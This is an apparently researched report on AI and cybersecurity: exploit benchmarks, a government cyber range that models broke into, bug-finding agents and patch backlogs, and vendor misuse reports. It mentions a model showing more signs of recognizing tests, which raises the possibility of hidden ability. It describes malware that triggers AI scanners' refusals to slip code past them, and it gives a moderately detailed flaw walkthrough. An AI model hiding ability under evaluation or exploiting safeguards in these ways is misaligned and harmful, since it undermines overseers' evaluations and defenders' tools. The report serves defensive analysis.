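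The gap has also varied from model to model since then. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had become better at finding flaws but was still substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A later Anthropic system card shows Mythos 5.1 well ahead of Opus 5 on almost every cyber test, including the Firefox test and both public exploit tests. OpenAI's Linux figures suggest that its security model has a much smaller gap than Opus 4.6 had. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 known Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 exploits with the same tools.

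A company could therefore release a model like Opus 5 widely and restrict one like Mythos 5, which would help defenders as long as attackers couldn't get a better model elsewhere. However, companies may not be able to create such a gap on purpose. Anthropic says it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's gains in both patching and exploiting to the same general improvements. Both points count against the hope behind Sonnet 4.5 that a developer could improve defensive skills without also improving offensive ones.

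Anthropic's long-run forecast is consistent with the reversal, because it never depended on models being bad at writing exploits. The reversal does more to weaken any claim that defenders are safe for now because models can find flaws but not exploit them. Such a claim needs a time limit, and in this case it would have held for only a few weeks.

### Simulated networks and the independent check

The companies run most of these tests on their own models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, provides an outside check by building cyber ranges, which are practice networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company.

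On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a US security firm, helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate weak path for models to find.

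Each model started from a machine that could reach the network but had no account on it. Its goal was to take administrator control of the Windows computers in the research division. AISI gave it no other instructions. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
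|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

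AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber ability. A model gets that rating if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal

OpenAI gave the companion model GPT-6.2 Sol the same rating, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Like OpenAI's lower "High" level, the rating depends only on attacks. AISI's support for the rating confirms that the models are dangerous, but does not show whether they help attackers more than defenders.

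Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's caveats. Several of them suggest that a real attack would be harder:

- AISI turned off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary user would not get the same help.
- Automatic protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
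- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The range had only software updates released before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The simulated company was therefore at least two months behind on patches. That delay is normal for many organizations, though it would be careless for a bank.

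Other differences could make real networks easier to attack. Many real companies have employees who can be tricked and old equipment that has been forgotten, while Zero Energy has neither. Few have had a government agency review their design. Most also use cloud services, which Zero Energy lacks and which could help either side. AISI adds that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the models' results. The test is strong evidence that these models can break into a well-designed network that nobody is watching, but weak evidence about whether they could break into one with an alert security team.

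### What the tests leave out

The absence of live defenders probably matters most. Even GPT-6.2 Astra typically spent 15 hours on Zero Energy, and throughout that time it would have faced the intruder's dilemma, because a single suspicious event could have led a security team to cut off the attack. AISI did not measure how often a team would have noticed the attack. The exploit tests have no defenders at all, since their targets are programs running alone.

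ExploitBench and ExploitGym also leave the flaw open for as long as the model is working. In reality, someone might fix it in the meantime, possibly with a patch written by a defender's own AI. A model that needs two days to produce an exploit could be useless against Google but very effective against a hospital that patches once a month, and its test score would not reflect that difference.

The $168 for Zero Energy is a fair estimate of what a run costs in model usage, because every GPT-6.2 Astra run succeeded. In a search for new flaws, by contrast, Carlini and colleagues found a serious flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in a run that cost under $50, but that was one of a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000. They warn that the lower figure makes sense only in hindsight. None of these figures includes what a criminal spends on choosing victims, avoiding the police and turning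 access into money.

These tests also don't measure how much effort it takes to stop an attack. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra could break into it in less than a day. Comparing those times exaggerates the attackers' advantage, since a company builds its network once and uses it for much more than keeping intruders out. A fairer comparison would count only the extra effort of the monitoring and patching that would have stopped the model.

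Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. A model could hide an ability but could not fake a break-in that AISI had checked, so high scores in attack tests are easier to trust than low ones.

### Testing both sides on the same flaws

Anthropic came closest to measuring both attack and defense in October 2025, when it asked Sonnet 4.5 to patch the CyberGym flaws as well as reproduce them. The model reproduced 66.7 percent of the flaws, but only 15 percent of its patches matched those written by human developers. The gap isn't reliable evidence of an advantage for attackers, because the two figures are not comparable. The higher one came from 30 tries at each flaw, and reproducing a flaw isn't the same as exploiting it.

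The grading was also stricter for patches. Claude graded its own patches and accepted one only if it did the same thing as the human patch, although developers can often fix a flaw correctly in several ways. Anthropic acknowledged that this method would reject some good patches. Its researchers checked a sample by hand, but only from the highest-scoring patches. The true success rate could therefore be well above 15 percent.

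Patching is still likely to be harder, because the model may have to work out from the code what the program is supposed to do. Endor Labs, a security company, tested Claude Fable 5 on fixing flaws in real code while keeping the program working. The model scored 59.8 percent for function but 19.0 percent for security. Endor Labs also noted that the cyber tests Anthropic highlighted for the model mostly measured how well it could reproduce flaws and carry out attacks.

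Those scores may understate what the best models can do for defenders. Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. Fable 5 has safeguards that block cybersecurity tasks, and they could have interfered with some of the repairs. If so, the safeguards that keep attackers from using a model also make it less useful to defenders who don't have trusted access.

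A direct test of the companies' claims would put an AI attacker and an AI defender on the same network, with the defender patching, watching for intruders and responding to them. Researchers would run the test first with an older model on both sides, then with a newer one. If attackers succeeded less often with the newer model, that would be evidence that better AI favors defenders on that kind of network. Zero Energy could serve as a starting point, but AISI has so far tested only the attacking side, and only with OpenAI's models. It expects to test other companies' models later.

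## What bug-finding agents have found and how much was fixed

AI companies have also used their models to find flaws in software that people use, and they often cite the number found as a sign that defenders can get ahead. Those numbers have grown enormously since 2024, but the number of fixes has grown much more slowly. Much of the disagreement about what the agents have achieved comes from people counting different things.

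### How a bug-finding agent works

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues described the procedure they used with Claude Mythos Preview. It requires surprisingly little instruction from people.

1. Researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection.
2. Claude rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. A file that reads raw data from the internet or checks users' logins might get a 5.
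3. The researchers start many copies of the model, each on a different file, beginning with the highest ratings. This makes it less likely that hundreds of copies will report the same flaw.
4. Each copy gets a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, guesses what could go wrong, and runs the program to test the guess. It then either reports that it found nothing or writes up the flaw, with steps to reproduce it and a working demonstration.
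5. Another copy of the model reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and interesting. This removes flaws that are technically real but would affect one user in a million.
6. Human experts reproduce the most serious flaws and judge their severity again.
7. Anthropic reports the confirmed flaws to the program's maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, often as volunteers. It normally publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner.

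The fourth step works best for memory errors, because a tool called Address Sanitizer reliably detects them while the program runs. The team had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. Logic bugs, such as showing a customer someone else's orders, have no such automatic check.

Mythos Preview, for example, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data over the internet, they number the bytes, and the receiver can report which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Mythos Preview found that the code checked the end of a reported range but not the start, which is usually harmless. It then found that the system would crash if a single report closed the only gap on the list and opened a new one.

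That can happen because the byte numbers wrap around to zero after about 4.3 billion. If an attacker sets the start of the range about 2.1 billion away from the real data, the arithmetic overflows and the start counts as both below one number and above a higher one, which would normally be impossible. An attacker could therefore crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted connections. This was the most serious flaw found in a thousand runs on OpenBSD, and it did not let the attacker take over the machine, which suggests that OpenBSD is well secured.

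### Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

Google reported its first success in November 2024. Its agent Big Sleep had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database program that most phones and browsers use, and the developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which only attackers knew about and were about to use. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attempt to exploit a flaw.

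This second case is unusually relevant to whether AI favors defenders, because Google said it had prevented an attack. But Google's threat researchers already had clues that attackers were preparing something, which helped guide Big Sleep's search. A defender without those clues could run the same agent and look in the wrong place.

Google's other agent, CodeMender, writes fixes. When Google announced it in October 2025, it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and people had reviewed each one. That is far fewer than the thousands of flaws reported in later announcements, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it.

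OpenAI introduced its agent Aardvark the same month and presented it as part of an effort to tip the balance toward defenders. Aardvark had found 92 percent of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of test projects. It had also found real flaws in open-source software, ten of which had received CVE numbers, the official identifiers for published vulnerabilities. In March 2026 OpenAI relaunched the agent as Codex Security. In 30 days of scanning customers' code, it had flagged 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones. OpenAI did not say how many of these were fixed.

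Microsoft has its own bug-finding system, MDASH, and was one of the first companies to get Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Microsoft expected its number of new patches to "continue trending larger for some time". Customers benefit from those patches once they install them, but each patch also adds to their work.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has published much more than the other companies about what happened after its models found flaws. When it launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, it said Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic hoped the project would help give defenders "a durable advantage", and promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws had been fixed.

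In an update on May 22, halfway to the deadline, Anthropic wrote that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. It considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

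Anthropic concluded that "Glasswing helps the most systemically important cyber defenders gain an asymmetric advantage." This is plausible for a partner that repairs what it finds, since few attackers had a comparable model in May. But the update did not include how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, so it only partly fulfilled the April promise. It did include signs that repairs were speeding up. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

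Some individual fixes were clearly valuable. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit that could forge the certificates browsers use to recognize a website. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked genuine. The wolfSSL developers have patched the flaw.

Outsiders could check little of this at first. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He also thought it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, and it has partly answered the objection with a public ledger. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, the ledger contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the description. When Anthropic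 later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This shows that Anthropic had the finding when it said so, but not that the flaw was serious.

### Firefox

The best case for defenders comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The Firefox team wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that it had been working around the clock since February 2026 to find and fix old flaws with AI. A scan with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. A scan with an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, released in April.

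According to PPC Land's *the firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found*, Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Firefox bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but they raised too many false alarms to use at scale. The newer system could run the browser and discard any suspected bug it could not reproduce, so Mozilla's engineers had fewer false alarms to investigate.

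Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said in this announcement that defenders can win "decisively", according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). He thought defenders could now find all the defects. Mozilla also observed that none of the bugs were beyond an elite human researcher, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. If that remains true, defenders have a fixed target, which is to find the bugs that the best human researchers could find. AI lets them do this much faster than any team of people could.

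Firefox shows that a well-run project can fix a large number of reported bugs within weeks, but its case is close to ideal. Mozilla pays its engineers, owns the code, decides when to release, can send updates directly to users, and worked with Anthropic for months. A volunteer who maintains a small library has none of these advantages.

The claim that defenders can find all the flaws is weaker, and curl's experience gives reason to doubt it. Curl is a data transfer program with billions of copies in everything from smart fridges to spacecraft. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that Mythos had found only one vulnerability in curl, and he called the publicity around the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". He wrote that by August 24 Mythos could find no more and OpenAI's Codex Security listed none. Fort (2026) reported in *AISLE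 Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the security company AISLE then ran its own AI system on curl and sent 29 reports, which led to six CVEs.

AISLE sells that system, so it had reason to publicize the result, but Stenberg himself posted the score of 29 to zero. Curl's October 14 release was to fix 22 more vulnerabilities, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), and Stenberg's team brought it forward by a few weeks because one of them was serious.

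The outcome of Lohn's thought experiment about a million ways in depended on whether a better AI finds everything that a worse one finds. On curl, at least, two of the best-known systems missed flaws that a third one found. A defender who has fixed everything one system reports may still be open to an attacker who uses another. The practical answer is to scan with several systems, which costs more and produces even more reports for someone to read.

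### Discovery and repair side by side

In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Part of the reason was that maintainers did not yet know about some of the flaws, because Anthropic had people check the most serious findings before reporting them, to avoid flooding maintainers. Anthropic has since published running totals for its scans of open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the totals for reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest ones.

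| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Both shares rose, but the gap between reports and patches widened. Over those 164 days, Claude models added about 91 candidates a day, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, and maintainers patched about three flaws a day. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws still open in November, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. This estimate is rough because some of the reports are probably wrong or not worth a patch, and maintainers may speed up.

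In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most of the 90-day windows were still open, it was probably missing some fixes that maintainers had made without announcing them, and the people fixing the flaws were already overloaded. It concluded that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

Part of the bottleneck is at Anthropic. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had been reported to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates, or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says many are real flaws that it has lacked the capacity to report. While a flaw goes unreported, its maintainer cannot start on a fix, and an attacker with a similar model might find it.

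By May 22, maintainers had patched 14 percent of the high- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic had reported (75 of 530) but only 2 percent of its other reports (22 of 1,066). They were starting with the worst bugs, so the overall fix rate makes the remaining danger look greater than it is.

Companies that scan their own code fix flaws much faster than open-source maintainers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool for business customers, companies used the publicly available model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. The flaws the companies patched may also have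 been easier to fix. Still, the comparison suggests that staff and authority over the code matter more than having the best model.

### The dispute over 217 fixes

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted 217 fixes for Glasswing's 37,966 findings and called this "a staggering failure". VulnCheck (2026) had counted 202 fixes in September, so by its count maintainers fixed only 15 more in two months, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings.

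Garrity took the 217 from entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger. Anthropic's own total for the same day is 629. The difference may arise because Anthropic's total includes flaws that maintainers fixed without publishing an advisory, and because most details appear in the ledger only after the disclosure window has closed. The larger figure is probably closer to the truth, because Garrity also found 442 CVEs that he could attribute to Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish a CVE when they have a fix.

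Dividing by 37,966 also makes the result look worse than it is, since Anthropic had reported only about an eighth as many flaws to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, published in the German publication KIberblick, that the public figures cover only open-source software. They leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patch in their own products.

But even by the most favorable public figures, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them after seven months. Garrity is right that fixes have fallen far behind discoveries, and Anthropic agrees. The company did not respond to a request for comment on his analysis before *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) was published.

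### What maintainers say

Maintainers mostly agree that AI reports have become good. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said the AI reports of about 18 months earlier were "appalling", but that Anthropic's, including ones nobody had checked, were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". He especially liked reports with a working exploit attached, because an engineer can verify those immediately. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes him while covering the new service, so he was perhaps more likely than most to be pleased.

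Mozilla describes the same change in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), which says that only a few months earlier, AI bug reports were known mostly as unwanted "slop". Anyone could produce a plausible but false report with little effort, and a maintainer then had to spend hours disproving it. Better reports remove much of that wasted work, but maintainers can no longer save time by ignoring them.

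In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that the reports are typically accurate, though far too wordy. People who dislike AI tell him to disregard them, but he argues that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI found it would leave users exposed. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in May, Stenberg wrote that more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the rate of 2024. He added that their quality was higher than ever and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, he wrote that he was getting about ten new reports a day.

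Since October 26, the curl team has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, and it keeps only the high and critical ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes that more people will help assess and fix these flaws, but admits that attackers will get "a slightly longer window of opportunity". Flaws are usually kept secret until a fix is ready, so the change hurts defenders, even though the flaws are minor. The team made the change because helpful people had sent in too many accurate reports for the maintainers to handle.

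Other maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to design patches. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends unreviewed findings directly to projects that ask for them. This removes the bottleneck of Anthropic's own review by leaving maintainers to check the findings. Anthropic acknowledges in *OSS Scanner* (2026) that many projects are already overwhelmed. These projects need help the most but are the least able to use the service, which Anthropic says is for projects that can keep up with verified serious reports.

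Curl signed up anyway, and on November 5 it received 45 vulnerability reports in a single email. Claude had rated one medium and the rest low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug, with no security impact | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The fix proposed in the last report would have created the vulnerability that the report described. Some of the other proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Two weeks later, 11 of the reported bugs were still open. Stenberg considered the reports high-quality but thought far too many bugs were labeled as vulnerabilities. He said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.

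AI can take over some of this work. Anthropic says that by June many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check code before release. But a maintainer still has to understand a patch before accepting it. Stenberg has also seen a steep rise in AI-assisted code contributions from people who don't seem to understand what they are submitting. Curl now limits each contributor to two open contributions at a time.

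### What the counts leave out

The success rate for curl's 45 reports depends on what counts as a success. The maintainers found a real problem in 41 of them (91 percent) but a vulnerability in only five (11 percent). Garrity used an early version of the curl results to question Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings are true positives. Anthropic's figure and curl's can both be right, because Anthropic's definition of a true positive in *About this dashboard* (2026) includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix. Curl's maintainers apply a stricter standard, which they had recently raised.

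Serious bugs are also unusually hard to find in curl because so many people have already searched it. Results were much better in a sample of 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner, which professional testers assessed across 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but already known or repeated, and one was invalid. Judging how good the agents are requires looking at both samples and at how Anthropic chose them.

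Severity ratings tend to fall as more people check them. In April, human reviewers agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. In May, Anthropic reported on 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094, or 62 percent of the total, as high or critical. Some decline is expected when reviewers check only the highest ratings, because those include most of the overestimates. The partners' count of 10,000 high or critical flaws might also fall if outsiders reviewed them.

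Duplicates inflate the totals too. According to Poireault, Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted all of its findings. In November its figure for such reports was 3,225. Anthropic says it stopped counting many findings that turned out to duplicate others of its own. The duplicates mostly reflect its agents finding the same bugs repeatedly, and maintainers had to read some of the repeats. Garrity took the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, but Anthropic uses a separate label for flaws that someone else had already reported.

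Many flaws are also in code that attackers could rarely reach. Stenberg describes AI models trying combinations of curl's options that no real program would use, until something unexpected happens. His team cannot dismiss such a report if the flaw technically qualifies as a vulnerability, because someone else could then assign it a CVE number, and everyone who uses curl may have to deal with a flaw that would never have hurt them.

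CVE counts can also understate what agents have found. Garrity's 442 are only about 0.5 percent of all the CVEs published in 2026, which makes Anthropic's contribution look tiny. But Mozilla groups bugs that it finds internally under a few shared CVE numbers, so a CVE count misses nearly all of the Firefox cleanup, the most successful so far. Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* reports that the official advisory for Firefox 150 has 41 entries, only three of which credit Claude. The article concludes that the rest of the 271 were minor, which is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's rating of 180 as high.

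None of these numbers measures how many attacks the fixes prevented. Garrity found evidence that attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws, one of them in the publishing software Ghost, and he suggests that the flaws were not very useful to attackers. He may be right, but flaws that defenders fix in time wouldn't appear on a list of exploited ones either, so a low count could come from a useless program or a very successful one. The share is also not far below the roughly 1.5 percent of all published flaws with confirmed attacks, and attackers have had little time to use the 442.

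The companies do report a few prevented attacks, such as Google's SQLite case. One Glasswing partner, a bank, used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls, but that was fraud detection, not bug-finding. To estimate what the thousands of fixes achieved, researchers would need to know how many of these flaws attackers had already found or would soon have found. Defenders usually learn that attackers know about a flaw only when one of them uses it.

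## What the companies' misuse reports show

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a series of misuse reports, which are the best public source on what attackers do with AI. In early 2025, Google mostly found attackers using AI to save time on familiar work. By November 2026, it was describing an attack that it believed had run from start to finish without a person.

### How a company learns of misuse

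An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can record what customers ask the model to do. Anthropic finds suspicious accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, then bans them. A company's records show an attacker's requests, but not always what the attacker did next. In late 2025, a group that Google calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for sensitive login details and email addresses. Google Threat Intelligence Group could link this to a real operation because it soon saw UNC6418 send phishing emails to all of those accounts.

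Attackers sometimes reveal more in their requests than they get from the model. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But the same user had asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, and OpenAI inferred that the effort was large and sustained.

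Google's second source is Mandiant, its unit that investigates break-ins at other organizations. Mandiant can study attacks that used any company's model. But it usually lacks the attackers' prompts, so it may have to infer from their files that they used AI.

Malware can contain more direct evidence. HONESTCUE, which Google's researchers found in September 2025, sends a fixed prompt to Gemini, gets code back, and runs that code in memory to download more malware. Anyone who takes the malware apart can read the prompt. The prompt looks harmless out of context, so a filter that checks only the prompt is unlikely to block it.

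When malware doesn't contact a model, analysts look for signs in the code that an AI wrote it. Google Threat Intelligence Group found such signs in two programs that attackers used against Ukrainian organizations. CANFAIL has comments explaining that certain blocks of code do nothing, and LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. Google thinks the attackers had a model write this filler to make the malware look harmless. The clues are persuasive here, but an attacker can easily delete comments, so this method is better at finding careless users of AI than careful ones.

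### What the companies cannot see

AI companies get no records when attackers run a model themselves. Google suspects UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, of installing an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had already broken into. The model used the victims' computing power, and no AI company received the prompts. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, earlier investigations found that the group had kept access to some research networks for more than a year. A model running inside such a network could stay hidden for as long as the intruders do.

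Attackers also hide behind other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described criminals who stole a victim's API key, the code that lets an organization's software use a paid AI service, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Their requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that some attackers use different models for different parts of an operation. If someone researches a target with ChatGPT, writes the tools with Claude and breaks in with an open-weight model, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sees the attack itself. Better safeguards could make this more common, because a company that gets better at catching serious attackers may drive them to other models. That company would then have fewer serious cases to report even if attacks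 were no rarer.

### OpenAI and Microsoft: few new abilities

OpenAI began reporting misuse in February 2024, at first with Microsoft. The two companies described five government-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models mainly for research, translation and basic coding. They found little that the groups could not have done with other tools. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). IT Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI still saw no evidence that its models were giving attackers new offensive abilities.

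Attackers could gain a great deal even if that finding is correct. A criminal who can write ten convincing phishing emails in the time one used to take has no new ability but will probably fool more people.

OpenAI's reports are a poor guide to trends in hacking because most of their cases don't involve it. Only two of the ten entries in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) are cyber operations. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) consists almost entirely of scams and influence campaigns, and even its case called "Cyber Special Operations" is about covert influence. The change between the two reports could easily reflect which investigations OpenAI had finished, so it does not mean that hackers had lost interest in ChatGPT.

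OpenAI's expectations of its own models changed faster than its findings about attackers. Two months after the October 2025 report, the company was planning as though each new model could develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. Misuse reports describe what attackers did months earlier with the models available then, so a reassuring report may be out of date by the time a stronger model comes out.

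### Google: from saving time to unattended attacks

The findings have changed quickly, and Google's series of reports shows this most clearly. The table lists what Google's researchers had seen by each report and what they said they had not seen. The findings for the January 2025 report come from *AI risk and resilience*, in which Google later looked back at it.

| Report | Seen | Not seen |
|---|---|---|
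| January 2025 | State-backed groups using AI to fix code, study flaws and write phishing emails | Much success in gaining new offensive abilities |
| November 2025 | Malware that changes its own code with AI while running | |
| February 2026 | More research and phishing, more experimental malware | Breakthroughs that fundamentally change the threat |
| May 2026 | A zero-day exploit that criminals probably developed with AI | |
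| September 2026 | AI agents stealing thousands of credentials in under six hours | Fully autonomous attacks on real targets |
| November 2026 | An attack with no person involved at any stage | |

The gap between the last two rows is only ten weeks, although the September report covered activity from the second quarter of the year.

Google described the November 2025 findings in two ways on the same day. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations", while a short summary by Google (2025) said they were "experimenting". "Experimenting" fits the HONESTCUE malware better, since Google's researchers judged that its author was probably one person or a small group still trying out the idea.

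The exploit Google reported in May 2026 was more serious. Criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once. It let anyone with a valid password skip the second login step in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. The tool's developers had written an exception into the code that contradicted their own rule requiring that step. This was a logic bug, which a fuzzer would miss but a model can find by reading the code.

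Google's researchers were highly confident that an AI model had helped the criminals find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. The script was full of tutorial-style explanations and textbook formatting, and it included an apparently invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Language models are good at finding this kind of flaw, as the researchers point out, but a person could also have found it and then asked a model to write the code. The researchers did not think the criminals had used Gemini, so Google probably had no prompts that could settle the question.

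Outsiders can check little of this because Google shared only limited information about the attackers and the target, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. After Google reported the flaw, the tool's maker released a patch, and Google wrote that its discovery may have prevented the attack. But according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own errors had probably interfered with the exploit, so the first attempt might have failed anyway.

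The attack in the September report succeeded. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), someone probably looking for money broke into an organization's cloud systems, then built a group of AI agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instructions. The agents scanned for targets, collected thousands of credentials, solved their own technical problems and switched network addresses without help. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses.

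ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* also credits the agents with the initial break-in, which would be a bigger achievement. But SiliconANGLE and CyberInsider both say the break-in happened before the agents were used, and they are probably right. Mandiant investigated the intrusion, so this case is better supported than the zero-day.

John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat researchers, concluded that people can assume every attacker now uses AI in some way and benefits from it. That assumption is sensible for planning a defense, but the published cases are far too few to prove it.

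According to the September report, some attackers put extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons into their malware. Google thinks they wanted to trigger AI companies' safeguards, so that AI security scanners would refuse to process the file and miss the malicious code further down. Defenders who rely on an AI scanner therefore need to treat a refusal as a warning sign.

### The first attack without a person

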